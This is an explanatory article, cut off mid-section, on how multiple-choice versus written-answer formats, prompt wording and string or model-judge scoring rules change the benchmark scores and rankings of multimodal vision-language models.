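# Written Answers or Multiple Choice: How the Question Format Shapes Scores of Multimodal Models

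## Two ways of asking a multimodal model the same question

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes images or other media together with text and produces text. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The model either writes an answer in its own words or picks one from a short list. A model's scores on the same material can differ by tens of points between the two formats, and the ranking of models can change too.

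### From a photograph to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words that it represents as lists of numbers, called vectors. An image has to be converted into the same form. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe the usual arrangement in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (VQA stands for visual question answering). A vision encoder turns the image into visual features, a projector converts those features into the kind of vector the language model uses for words, and the language model receives the visual and text tokens as a single sequence.

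The image takes up most of that sequence. Idefics3, an open model described by Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues (2024) in *Building and better understanding vision-language models*, cuts each image into tiles of 364 by 364 pixels, adds a shrunken copy of the whole image, and encodes each tile and the copy as 169 visual tokens. A photograph of 1456 by 1092 pixels becomes twelve tiles plus the copy, or 2,197 visual tokens, while a question such as "What airline is this?" needs about half a dozen text tokens. According to a survey by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Frontier Vision-Language Models*, the developers of newer families such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 train one network on text and images together, and the separate projector shrinks or disappears.

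Both designs produce text one token at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, one of those tokens is added to the answer, and the model repeats this with the longer sequence. An evaluator can therefore use either the text the model generates or, where the developer gives access to them, the probabilities the model assigns to texts the evaluator chooses.

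An item is one test question with its image and accepted answer, called the reference answer. A scoring rule compares the model's output with the reference answer and usually gives the item a one or a zero, though some rules allow partial credit. Accuracy is the average score over all items, and leaderboards rank models by it. Random guessing among k options scores 1/k on average, or 25% with four options, which is called the chance level. Guessing a written answer scores close to zero unless the question calls for yes or no.

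### Templates with and without options

Evaluators usually write prompts with a template, a fixed wording with slots that a program fills in for each item. Laurençon and colleagues print the templates they used for Idefics3. For TextVQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, the template contains an instruction to answer "using as few words as possible" and six further instructions, such as leaving out full stops and quotation marks. For MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark, the template has a slot for the question, followed by lettered slots for the choices and the line "Answer with the letter."

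A multiple-choice prompt is therefore also a template, so the usual name for the other format, template-based generation, is a little misleading. The formats differ in whether the template's slots include candidate answers. Template-based generation provides none, and the model fills in or answers the template in its own words. In multiple-choice prompting, the model must name one of the candidates, usually by its option label, the letter or number before it. The wrong options are called distractors.

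### Two decisions, four forms

Those definitions still combine two decisions. An evaluator can separately choose whether to show the model the options and whether to accept only answers from a list, which gives four forms of the same item.

*What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example that shows how the two ways of asking differ. The image shows a jet on a runway, and the question is "What airline is this?" The model wrote "Air France", but the benchmark marked it wrong because the reference answer was "Airfrance", without the space. The original item has no options, so the three distractors in the table are invented.

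| Form | Options visible? | Output restricted to the list? | What the model receives with the photograph | What the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a label | Yes | Yes | "What airline is this?", then A. Lufthansa, B. Air France, C. KLM, D. Delta, and an instruction to answer with the letter | The letter, here "B" |
| Writing out an option's text | Yes | No | The question, the four names without letters, and an instruction to write the correct name | The words the model writes |
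| Writing freely | No | No | The question and an instruction to give a short, exact answer | The words the model writes |
| Ranking unseen candidates | No | Yes | The question alone | Whichever of the four names has the highest probability |

The spelling of the reference matters differently in each row. It has no effect when the model picks a label, because the scoring rule compares only letters. When the model writes out an option's text, it can copy the accepted spelling, such as "Airfrance", from the list. A model that writes freely has to choose a spelling without seeing the accepted one. It must also decide how specific to be, since "a French airline" is true of the jet but would probably get no credit.

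Ranking needs a little more explanation, because the model in this case writes nothing at all. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call it cloze prompting, after the fill-in-the-blank exercise. The evaluator appends each candidate to the question in turn and looks up how probable the model finds it. Write $v$ for the image, $q$ for the question, $o_1, \dots, o_k$ for the options and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_k$ for their labels. (Robinson and his co-authors worked with text alone, so their version has no $v$.) Ranking selects the option with the largest

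$$P(o_j \mid v, q),$$

whereas picking a label selects the one with the largest

$$P(\ell_j \mid v, q, o_1, \dots, o_k).$$

In the label formula, the options are part of the model's input, to the right of the bar, so the model can compare them, whereas in the ranking formula the model scores each option separately.

The probability of a text depends on how ordinary the text is as well as on whether it answers the question. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a question about which quotation comes from *Macbeth*, where the right line may score lower than a wrong one because Shakespeare's English is unusual. "Airfrance" could score lower than "Lufthansa" for the same reason, even in a model that recognises the livery. Longer names also tend to score lower, because the probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Evaluators correct for this by taking the nth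 root of the probability for a name of n tokens, or by dividing it by the probability of the name after the word "Answer:" without the question.

These details can change scores considerably. Robinson and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model, on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. Ranking gave 43.0% with raw probabilities, 51.4% with the correction for length and 65.6% with the other correction. Picking a label gave 83.0%. Across 20 datasets, labels beat ranking on 16, and the mean gap was 9.7 points. But GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI had built Codex, did better with ranking on OpenBookQA, scoring 57.4% under the best ranking method and 41.4% under labels. They attribute the reversal to GPT-3's poor ability to match letters to options. These are old, text-only models, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models perform, but they show that no form is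 easier for every model.

In practice, answers in the table's "restricted" column are not always restricted. If the evaluator compares the probabilities of the labels A to D, the answer must be one of the four. But if the model generates text, a weak model may ignore the instruction "Answer with the letter" and reply with a sentence about the aircraft. *MMBench*, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2023, handles such replies by having a language model extract the choice from them. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) recommends a hybrid for text models, in which the prompt shows all the options and the evaluator ranks their full texts by probability. The options are visible and the output is restricted, as with labels, but the evaluator does not score the letters.

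It is useful to separate the two decisions because the usual comparison, between picking a label and writing freely, changes both at once. Suppose a model scores 80% with labels and 55% in its own words. The options may have helped by supplying a name that the model could pick from a list but not produce unaided. Or its free answers may have been correct just as often but lost marks for their wording. Either could produce the 25-point gap. Having the model write out an option's text, and scoring that by the same rule as the free answer, would only partly separate these explanations, because visible options also give the model the expected wording.

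### Validity and reliability

In testing theory, a score can lack validity or reliability. Validity is how well the score supports a conclusion about an ability, and reliability is how far the score stays the same when irrelevant details of the test change.

The jet is an example of poor validity. A reader would conclude from the score of zero that the model could not identify the airline, which is false. But validity is a property of the conclusion more than of the score. If the output were going straight into a database that listed the carrier as "Airfrance", the reader could correctly conclude from the same zero that the lookup would fail.

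Ye and colleagues report an extreme case of unreliable scoring. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on TextVQA with seven wordings of the same request for a short answer. It scored 25.8% with the instruction "Provide a brief, exact answer" and 89.2% with "Give only the final short answer". The photographs and questions were identical, but under the first wording the model gave long answers, which the scoring rule rejected. Ye and colleagues rightly treat this model as an outlier. Over the same seven wordings, the verdict on a TextVQA item changed on average 3.7% of the time for InternVL3-8B and 6.7% of the time for Gemma3-12B, two other open models. Changes of this size still matter when neighbouring models on a leaderboard are a point apart.

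A format can give consistent scores without measuring ability well, and vice versa. A string rule, which compares the characters of the answer with those of the reference, will wrongly reject "Air France" on every run. Long written answers are closer to what people want from these models, but they need a grader, and Kim and Jung (2025), in *KOFFVQA*, argue that a model judge (a language model that decides whether an answer is correct) can be subjective and inconsistent. The two properties are still linked, because if rewording a prompt moves a score from 25.8% to 89.2%, at least one of those numbers is a bad measure of how well the model reads signs.

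### How the formats came and went

Both formats go back to the start of the field. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected about 760,000 questions on photographs and drawn scenes, with ten human answers to each, and had systems write short answers. Of the human answers, 89.32% were a single word, which made automatic comparison feasible. The same dataset had a multiple-choice version with 18 options per question, some of them guesses by people who had not seen the picture. A year later the review *Visual Question Answering* (2016) objected that multiple choice can reduce the task to spotting the right answer, and argued that a system should be able to work without being given candidates. But written answers became harder to score once models began to phrase them freely instead of choosing from a fixed vocabulary, and newer benchmarks turned to multiple choice. *MMBench* (2023)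 has more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions, and Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, assembled 11,500 college-level problems in 30 subjects, mostly with four options. By the next year, according to *MMMU-Pro* (2024), developers were routinely reporting MMMU results when they released a model. In 2025, researchers again made the case for written answers. Kim and Jung built a Korean benchmark of 275 questions in which a judge marks free answers against criteria fixed in advance for each question. Rosenthal and colleagues ranked seven open models under both formats and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.67 on one benchmark, 0.52 on another and 0.09 on a third. In 2026 Ye and colleagues examined the scoring of short written answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open models, and found that for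 all six, some answers marked wrong were correct.

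## What an answer template fixes and what it rewards

When a model sees no options, only the template indicates what kind of answer the benchmark accepts. For example, the reference answer for a photograph of a herring gull might be "Herring Gull", but "Bird", "gull", "Larus argentatus" and "This is an adult herring gull on a railing" could also be true. The template partly determines which answer the model writes.

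### Three kinds of template

The simplest answer template adds a length instruction to the question, such as "Answer the question using a single word or phrase". This rules out the sentence about the railing but allows the other three answers. To specify how specific the answer should be, the evaluator has to change the question. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a benchmark about birds, has separate templates for the common name, the scientific name and the genus.

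Models also differ in how well they follow length instructions, and these differences depend on how the instructions are worded. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested up to thirteen models on 100 writing tasks without images, with requirements such as an exact number of words or a range of 8 to 12. They reworded the requirements without changing what counted as success. Under the most disruptive wording, 24.1% of the model pairs swapped order in the ranking, and a different model came first.

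A sentence with a blank, such as "The bird in this picture is a ___", restricts the grammar of the answer more tightly. The model has to supply a noun, and strictly speaking one that doesn't start with a vowel sound, which rules out "osprey". But the model can still choose how specific to be. According to *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model could get a perfect score for precision, which penalises only wrong information, by answering "Bird" every time.

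The third kind is a list of formatting rules, such as the six in the TextVQA prompt that Laurençon and colleagues adopted from the developers of Gemini. The rules ban full stops and quotation marks, require yes or no for binary questions and the time shown in the image for questions about time, and favour answers of one or two words. Most of them keep a correct answer from failing a character comparison because of its format. The sixth changes the task by forbidding common-sense knowledge, on the grounds that the answer is in the image, so a model that recognises an airline by its colours should still answer from the lettering. "Air France" obeys all six rules but would still score lower than "Airfrance". The DocVQA prompt, for questions about scanned documents, comes closer to settling such cases because it forbids the model to reformat the text it reads.

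### Why a template score is a lower bound

If the wording of a template affects the answer, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. Researchers first found this in text models. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a test built largely from facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. A template for the relation turns the fact into "Dante was born in ___". The model ranks every word in a fixed vocabulary by how likely it is to fill the blank, and the evaluator checks the rank of the correct word.

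A model that ranks "Florence" first presumably has the fact stored. A model that does not may lack the fact, or this sentence may have failed to draw it out where "Dante came from the city of ___" would have succeeded. Write $c_i(t) = 1$ if the model gets fact $i$ right under template $t$, and 0 otherwise. Then for $n$ facts

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{t'} c_i(t').$$

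The left side is the score under one template, and the right side is the share of facts that at least one wording elicits. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that automatic searches for better prompts raised scores on LAMA's facts.

However, the inequality bounds what a model knows only if its correct answers come from knowledge. The same review cites evidence that BERT, an early Google language model, could guess answers from superficial word cues. Its accuracy fell sharply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes how to build such tests, for instance by putting a wrong word and a question mark before the sentence.

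Guessing becomes a bigger problem as the evaluator tries more wordings. Suppose a model ignores the images and answers every yes-or-no question with "yes" under one template and "no" under another. For every item, at least one wording then produces the right answer, so the right side of the inequality is 100%. The argument is much more reliable for answers that are hard to guess, such as the name of a species.

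### Fixed sentences against natural ones

Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, measured how much a template can hide. The 16 models they tested handle only text and are small by current standards, with at most 355 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model ranked candidate answers for a blank. In the template-based condition, the blank was in a fixed sentence where only the subject changed, such as "Tasos Neroutsos (born ___)". In the template-free condition, it was in a sentence from real text, such as "Neroutsos was born in Athens in ___ to a wealthy family".

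Two of their datasets, Google-RE and T-REx, have both versions of the same facts. On Google-RE the models' average accuracy was 9.4% with natural sentences and 2.5% with templates, and on T-REx it was 21% and 11%. BERT-large, the best model on both, fell from 56% to 30% on T-REx according to the results table. (The paper's headline drop of 42 points uses a figure of 72% that appears only in the text.)

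The two methods also ordered the models differently. On Google-RE, Bioformer, a biomedical model, came seventh with natural sentences and fifteenth with templates, while RoBERTa-base rose from twelfth to seventh. The top five hardly changed. The lower template ranks are less meaningful, because every model from ninth place down got under half a percent of the template items right, and Bioformer got only about six of 6,110.

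Shaier and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap. One is that models tended to repeat the same few answers to a template whatever its subject, and did so less with natural sentences. Another is that some templates are unfamiliar. The average score was 8.9 on "(born ___)" and close to zero on "was born in ___" and "died in ___". This comparison is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, because the first blank stands for a date and the other two for places, and the models may just be better at recalling dates.

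They conclude that natural sentences are better for measuring how much a model knows, because they give a higher lower bound. This conclusion is premature, because a natural sentence often contains extra clues, such as the subject's nationality or profession, that help a model guess. The sentences in these two datasets also come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training data, so BERT may have remembered the sentence as well as the fact. *MALAMUTE* (Shaier, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports a still higher bound for models of this type when the prompt is a whole textbook paragraph, but a paragraph gives a model even more clues.

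### What a request for brevity costs

In a similar experiment on multimodal models, *You May Speak Freely* (Lawrence, Saha and colleagues, 2025) asked three open models to name birds, flowers, aircraft, cars and dishes in photographs. It compared the question "What is the species of bird in this image?" on its own with the same question plus a request to answer with the species only, and averaged each result over 15 paraphrases.

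They also scored the answers in two ways. In the direct method, software restricts the model's output to the names in the dataset. In the two-step method, the model first answers freely. It then receives its own answer and the list of names, without the photograph, and must pick the name that the answer indicates. The table gives the accuracy on a set of 200 kinds of bird.

| Model | Direct, bare question | Direct, brevity request | Two-step, brevity request | Two-step, bare question |
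|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.9% | 40.1% | 47.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 7.7% | 42.3% | 47.0% | 49.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 2.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% | 18.5% |

The same request for brevity raises Qwen's score by 39 points under one scoring method and lowers it by 12 under the other. The rise probably comes from the blocking. A model that would naturally begin "The bird in this image" is forced to start with a species name instead, and its probabilities for names at that point mean little. When the prompt asks for a brief answer, a name becomes the natural first word.

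The fall is closer to what the lower-bound argument predicts. In the two-step method, the length of the answer does not affect the scoring, yet dropping the request helped in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. Extra room to reason does not seem to explain this, because Qwen's score on birds fell to 54.9% when Lawrence and colleagues made it begin with "Let's think step by step". Longer answers may instead give the second step more information for choosing from the list. In a hand-labelled sample, about 35% of the free answers named something that was not on the list, and the second step can turn a near miss such as "Glaucous Gull" into the listed "Glaucous-winged Gull". Some of the 12 points may therefore come from the list rather than the photograph.

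### Familiarity with the benchmark's style

Some models need less guidance from a template because they were trained on data from the benchmark. Answers in VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, are usually one or two words long. Laurençon and colleagues point out that GPT-4V scored 77.2 on it and Gemini 1.0 Ultra 77.8, even with prompts that clearly specified this format. Two far smaller models whose training included some VQAv2 data did better. MM1-3B-Chat scored 82.0, and moondream2, with 1.9 billion parameters, scored 79.4.

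The models date from 2023 and 2024, and moondream2 was not considered the more capable one. Laurençon and colleagues attribute the result to the benchmark's template, and answer style is surely part of the explanation. But training on VQAv2 also teaches a model which questions recur and which answers the annotators tend to prefer, and the four scores can't distinguish the effect of this knowledge from that of a habit of writing short answers.

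The habit is easy to trace in the LLaVA family of open models. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that the original LLaVA was hard to evaluate on VQAv2 because the benchmark requires short answers. The training data for its successor, LLaVA-1.5, included many such answers. According to *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025), only about a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's visual instructions were open conversation. The rest called for restricted or brief answers, such as a single word, a choice or a short caption. Laurençon and colleagues went further with Idefics3, training it on TextVQA and DocVQA with the same prompts they later used to test it. They also mention that models trained on such data tend to give terse replies, which users often like less.

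A more recent result looks similar. On ST-VQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, Ye and colleagues measured 84.3% for InternVL3-8B and 76.4% for GPT-5.4, a far newer commercial model that they tested on a sample of 500 items. Wording explains only a little of the gap, which shrinks from 7.9 to 6.0 points when a model judge restores answers that were wrongly rejected. Training on similar items might explain the rest, but their experiment did not vary the training.

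Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Scaling Effect of Instruction Templates for Training Multimodal Language Model*, trained LLaVA-1.5 repeatedly on the same 665,000 examples, phrasing the instructions with anywhere from 10 to 15,000 templates. They tested each version on 25 new templates they wrote by hand. Most versions beat the one trained on the original wording. The smaller model did best with 5,000 templates and the larger with 100, and at those settings scores also varied less from one test template to another. Since the images and questions were the same throughout, the gain must come from training on varied instructions. However, the test items were multiple-choice, so this is only indirect evidence about written answers.

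### Seven rewordings of one request

Wording can affect scores even when the evaluator means to keep the request the same. For multiple-choice prompts, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, found differences in accuracy of up to 15%. Ye and colleagues ran the equivalent test for short written answers, using seven wordings. Their baseline prompt ended its instruction with "Give a short exact answer only". Five variants rephrased the instruction, for instance as "Reply with only the short exact answer", and two put a brief request after the question. The models always generated the most probable next token, so random sampling should not explain the differences.

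The test covered five benchmarks besides TextVQA. For two of the models, the table shows the average share of verdicts that changed and, in brackets, the average score change in points.

| Benchmark | Gemma3-12B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in photographs) | 6.3% (−2.4) | 2.9% (+0.3) |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 6.7% (−2.6) | 3.7% (+0.6) |
| DocVQA (documents) | 20.4% (−16.8) | 8.5% (−6.8) |
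| InfographicVQA (infographics) | 29.4% (−14.8) | 15.7% (−8.8) |
| ChartQA, human-written | 7.1% (−1.5) | 5.4% (−1.5) |
| ChartQA, machine-generated | 3.1% (−1.3) | 1.8% (−0.5) |

Many of these changes don't show up in the score because they partly cancel out. If a fraction $f$ of the verdicts change and the score changes by $d$, then $(f-d)/2$ of the items went from right to wrong and $(f+d)/2$ from wrong to right, provided that the scoring rule gives no partial credit. For Gemma on the human-written chart questions, 4.3% of the items went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, so the score fell by 1.5 points.

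"Answer in one word or number" is a different request when the correct answer is a full name or a list, so it is doubtful that all seven variants are benign, as Ye and colleagues call them. Their figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fit this objection. With this wording, the model scored 9.4 points lower on ST-VQA and 5.8 lower on DocVQA than with "Give only the final short answer", but only 0.7 lower on the machine-generated chart questions, where most answers are numbers, dates or yes and no. On ST-VQA and DocVQA, the model may have lost points by following the instruction.

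A verdict can change because the model gave a different answer, or because it gave the same answer in a form the scoring rule treats differently. To tell these apart, Ye and colleagues compared two automatic scores: the benchmark's usual "official score" and a "true score" computed after restoring accepted references that were missing from some of their files. Both scores should fall if a rewording changes the answer itself, but the official score should fall further than the true score if only the form changes, because the true score's longer list of references may still contain the new form.

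Across four open models, the five rephrased instructions lowered the official score by an average of 6.7 points and the true score by 2.8. The two requests placed after the question lowered the official score by 4.7 points, while the true score rose by 0.5. Ye and colleagues infer that the rephrased instructions partly changed what the models answered, and that the two requests mainly changed whether their answers were scored as correct.

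The method is less precise than the names of the scores suggest, because the true score still depends on comparing characters. A correct answer in a form that no reference lists also lowers it, so some of the 2.8 points may come from which answer forms are accepted. Ye and colleagues say that their rewordings do not separate the form of an answer from the model's behaviour on the task, and they claim only that the scores are unstable.

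*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced a model's internal representations of the text tokens and checked whether its answer then followed the information in the text tokens or in the image tokens. The dominant source stayed the same across four paraphrases of each task. Rewording a question therefore seems to leave the model's main route from image to answer unchanged, but the answer can still be wrong, or correct in a form that the benchmark rejects.

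## Deciding whether a written answer is correct

The scoring rule determines whether a benchmark rejects a correct answer. Most short-answer benchmarks use a string rule, which compares characters, takes almost no compute, and always gives the same verdict on the same text. The alternative is a model judge, which compares meanings but makes its own mistakes.

### Four string rules

Exact match scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. Evaluators usually clean up both strings first. *StaR-KVQA* (2025) describes a common clean-up that lowercases the text, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. With this clean-up, the answer "Air France." becomes "air france" but the reference becomes "airfrance", so the answer still scores 0 because of the space.

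VQA accuracy compares the answer with ten human answers. Agrawal and colleagues defined it as

$$\min\left(\frac{h}{3},\,1\right),$$

where $h$ is the number of people who gave that answer. If eight people had typed "Airfrance" and two "Air France", the model's answer would earn 2/3. The rule accepts any answer that enough people give, even when these answers contradict each other. According to *Visual Question Answering*, on more than 13% of the yes-or-no questions about photographs in the original dataset, more than three people said "yes" and more than three said "no". Either answer then gets full marks.

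On ST-VQA, a model may misread a single letter in a photograph. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019), proposed a softer rule called ANLS, short for average normalized Levenshtein similarity. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a number between 0 and 1, written $\mathrm{NL}$. An answer $\hat a$ then scores, against a reference $a$,

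$$s(a,\hat a)=\begin{cases}1-\mathrm{NL}(a,\hat a) & \text{if } \mathrm{NL}(a,\hat a)<0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

ANLS takes the best score for each item that has several references, then averages the scores over all items. The version in *InfographicVQA* (2021) also converts both strings to lower case. Deleting the space from the ten-character string "air france" gives "airfrance", so $\mathrm{NL}$ is 1/10 and the answer scores 0.9.

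The cut-off at 0.5 is meant to separate misreadings from wrong answers, since an answer with half its characters wrong is probably a different piece of text. But a short wrong answer can closely resemble the right one. "1984" differs from "1985" in one of four characters, so it scores 0.75.

For charts, where a model has to estimate values from an axis, the usual rule is relaxed accuracy. It accepts a number $\hat y$ if

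$$\frac{|\hat y-y|}{|y|}\le 0.05,$$

where $y$ is the reference. Anything that is not a number must match exactly, as *CHAOS* (2025) explains. A 5% tolerance is sensible for the height of a bar, but *ChartM³* (2025) points out that if the correct answer is the year 2000, everything from 1900 to 2100 passes. "5 meters", on the other hand, fails against "5". *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps the tolerance for quantities but requires an exact match for years and uses ANLS for text.

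The table applies three of the rules to the same answers.

| Answer | Reference | Exact match | ANLS | 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France | Airfrance | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The airline is Air France | Airfrance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Australia | Austria | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 1984 | 1985 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 meters | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ANLS can give a score of 0.75 to a wrong year and 0 to a full sentence that names the right airline. Scoring rules also differ between benchmarks. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) lists VQA accuracy as the official rule for TextVQA and VQAv2, ANLS for DocVQA and InfographicVQA, and relaxed accuracy for ChartQA.

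### An audit of rejected answers

Ye and colleagues measured how often such rules reject correct answers. Their six benchmarks contain more than 41,000 questions. Four open models (InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision) answered all of them, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered samples of 200 or 500 questions per benchmark. The automatic rules marked 37,033 answers wrong ("official errors"). DeepSeek-Chat, a text model, then judged whether each of these answers was equivalent to a reference answer, using the question but not the image.

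To check the judge, people labeled 570 of the errors. The human majority agreed with 97.6% of the judge's acceptances, and the judge accepted 95.5% of the answers that people accepted. A second judge, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave the same verdict as the first on 89.5% of all the errors. It accepted slightly more of them, 33.7% against 31.5%, but the two judges' acceptance rates were almost perfectly correlated across the six benchmarks.

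The table shows the share of official errors that the first judge accepted, and how many points a model's score gains if these answers count as correct.

| Benchmark | Four open models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gain in points, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | 28.5–47.7% | 20.7% | 39.8% | 7.5–10.8 |
| TextVQA | 21.2–32.2% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 3.4–6.1 |
| DocVQA | 18.9–46.1% | 30.4% | 77.8% | 1.4–3.5 |
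| InfographicVQA | 7.2–9.2% | 9.5% | 50.0% | 1.8–4.0 |
| ChartQA, human-written | 6.6–14.1% | 15.8% | 30.8% | 1.5–3.0 |
| ChartQA, machine-generated | 0.0–4.1% | 30.4% | 28.6% | 0.0–3.5 |

Accepting a large share of a model's errors as correct can raise its score by only a few points, because the gain is that share multiplied by the error rate. GPT-5.4 made about nine errors on its 200 DocVQA items, so accepting seven of them adds 3.5 points. InternVL3 got 15.7% of ST-VQA items wrong, and accepting 47.7% of those errors adds 7.5 points.

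On the machine-generated chart questions, the judge accepted almost none of the open models' errors. The higher shares for the two commercial models come from 23 errors by Sonnet and seven by GPT-5.4. Sonnet's official score, corrected score, gain and share all match its DocVQA figures, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Ye and colleagues name ANLS as the scoring rule only for DocVQA and InfographicVQA, although its inventors designed it for ST-VQA. If Ye's team scored ST-VQA with a stricter rule, that choice caused part of the undercount, because ANLS would have given a slightly misspelled answer most of the credit.

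They also sorted the items by type of answer. For the open models, the judge accepted 39.2% of the errors on answers with several parts, 36.4% on text to be read from the image, 21.4% on codes, and 21.1% on answers that were a number, a date, or yes or no. In one case the reference listed two countries, Austria and Chile, and the model wrote "Austria and Chile". In another, the model gave a medicine's name as "SEPTRA Suspension" instead of "SEPTRA". A number can be written in fewer ways, which helps explain the result for the machine-generated chart questions, where 86.4% of the answers are a number, a date, or yes or no.

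But answer type explains less than this breakdown suggests. About 42% of all items, including nearly half of ST-VQA, fit none of the four types. Answer type accounts for 2.4% of the variation in the judge's verdicts, and the item's benchmark accounts for 5.0%. Most of the variation is therefore among items of the same type or from the same benchmark.

The undercount can be much larger when a prompt is vague about length. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) asked models to answer VQAv2 with short words or phrases "if possible". GPT-4o scored 32% under the official rule and 88% after people corrected the wrongly rejected answers. Across 12 models, the official scores barely correlated (0.09) with those of a judge that closely reproduced the human corrections. A stricter prompt would probably have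 prevented much of this, since the older GPT-4V scored far higher on VQAv2 with a prompt that specified the format.

### Repairing the comparison automatically

Fixed rules can recover some wrongly rejected answers without a judge. Ye and colleagues wrote rules that, for example, reduce "Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m." to the accepted "May 3, 2006". Trimming the models' answers raised the open models' overall score by 0.26 points, accepting more forms of the reference answers raised it by 1.06, and doing both raised it by 1.34. The biggest gains were 2.14 points on the human-written chart questions and, by answer type, 3.61 points on answers with several parts. Applying both sets of rules to 166,731 answers took about 45 seconds on an 80-core machine.

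Widening the references helped four times as much as trimming the answers, so narrow references seem to cause more of the repairable losses than wordy answers do. This may be why rewording the prompt doesn't reliably help, since the model still has to produce the form the benchmark accepts without being told what it is. However, the repair recovered only 17.44% of the answers that the judge had accepted. The rest often involve paraphrases or alternative names, which simple rules miss.

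The repair turned only four correct answers into errors, but it may have accepted a larger number of wrong answers. The published rates imply that it restored about 2,240 answers, and that the judge had accepted about 2,000 of these and rejected the rest, roughly one in ten.

The main audit cannot detect wrongly accepted answers at all, because Ye and colleagues sent only official errors to the judge. A full correction would be

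$$\text{corrected score} = \text{official score} + \text{wrongly rejected} - \text{wrongly accepted},$$

and they estimated only the middle term. Their corrected scores can never be lower than the official ones, even on charts, where a year that is wrong by a decade passes under the 5% tolerance.

### How a model judge works

An evaluator who uses a judge often starts with exact match, because it settles the easy cases without calling the judge. If the strings differ, a program fills a judging template with the question, the reference and the model's answer, and sends it to the judge, which is a language model. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) prints such a template for short questions about images. Its instructions are to look for the core factual answer even in a full sentence, ignore small differences in spelling, and reply only "Correct" or "Incorrect". The program records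 the reply as a one or a zero. On the airline item, the judge should treat "Air France" and "Airfrance" as the same answer.

The evaluator can also leave out the reference, but the judge then has to work out for itself whether the answer is right. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this task from answer matching, in which the judge only has to decide whether the model's response $r$ and the reference $a$ mean the same as answers to the question $q$. Without the reference, the judge must decide whether $r \in A_q$, where $A_q$ is the set of all correct answers to $q$.

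Matching an answer to a reference is usually easier than judging it without one, but there are exceptions. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, checking an answer for a loop is easy, but telling whether two large networks are the same can be very hard. Matching also fails when a question has several correct answers and the benchmark lists only one. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that rely on references make mistakes when the references are incomplete, while judges without references tend to accept too many wrong answers.

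For visual questions, the evaluator must also decide whether to show the judge the image. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a benchmark about long documents, withholds the document to keep the judge from misreading it or coming up with a new "correct" answer. The drawback is that the judge also cannot check whether an unlisted answer is true of the image.

### How closely answer matching agrees with people

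Chandak and colleagues compared these methods on text benchmarks. They measured agreement with Scott's π,

$$\pi=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both graders accept half the answers, chance agreement is 50%, so agreeing on 86% gives a π of 0.72.

The comparison began with hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark where software can check a written answer against the reference. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and each method graded the answers.

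| Grading method | Agreement with the software (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Ranking unseen options by probability | 0.07 |

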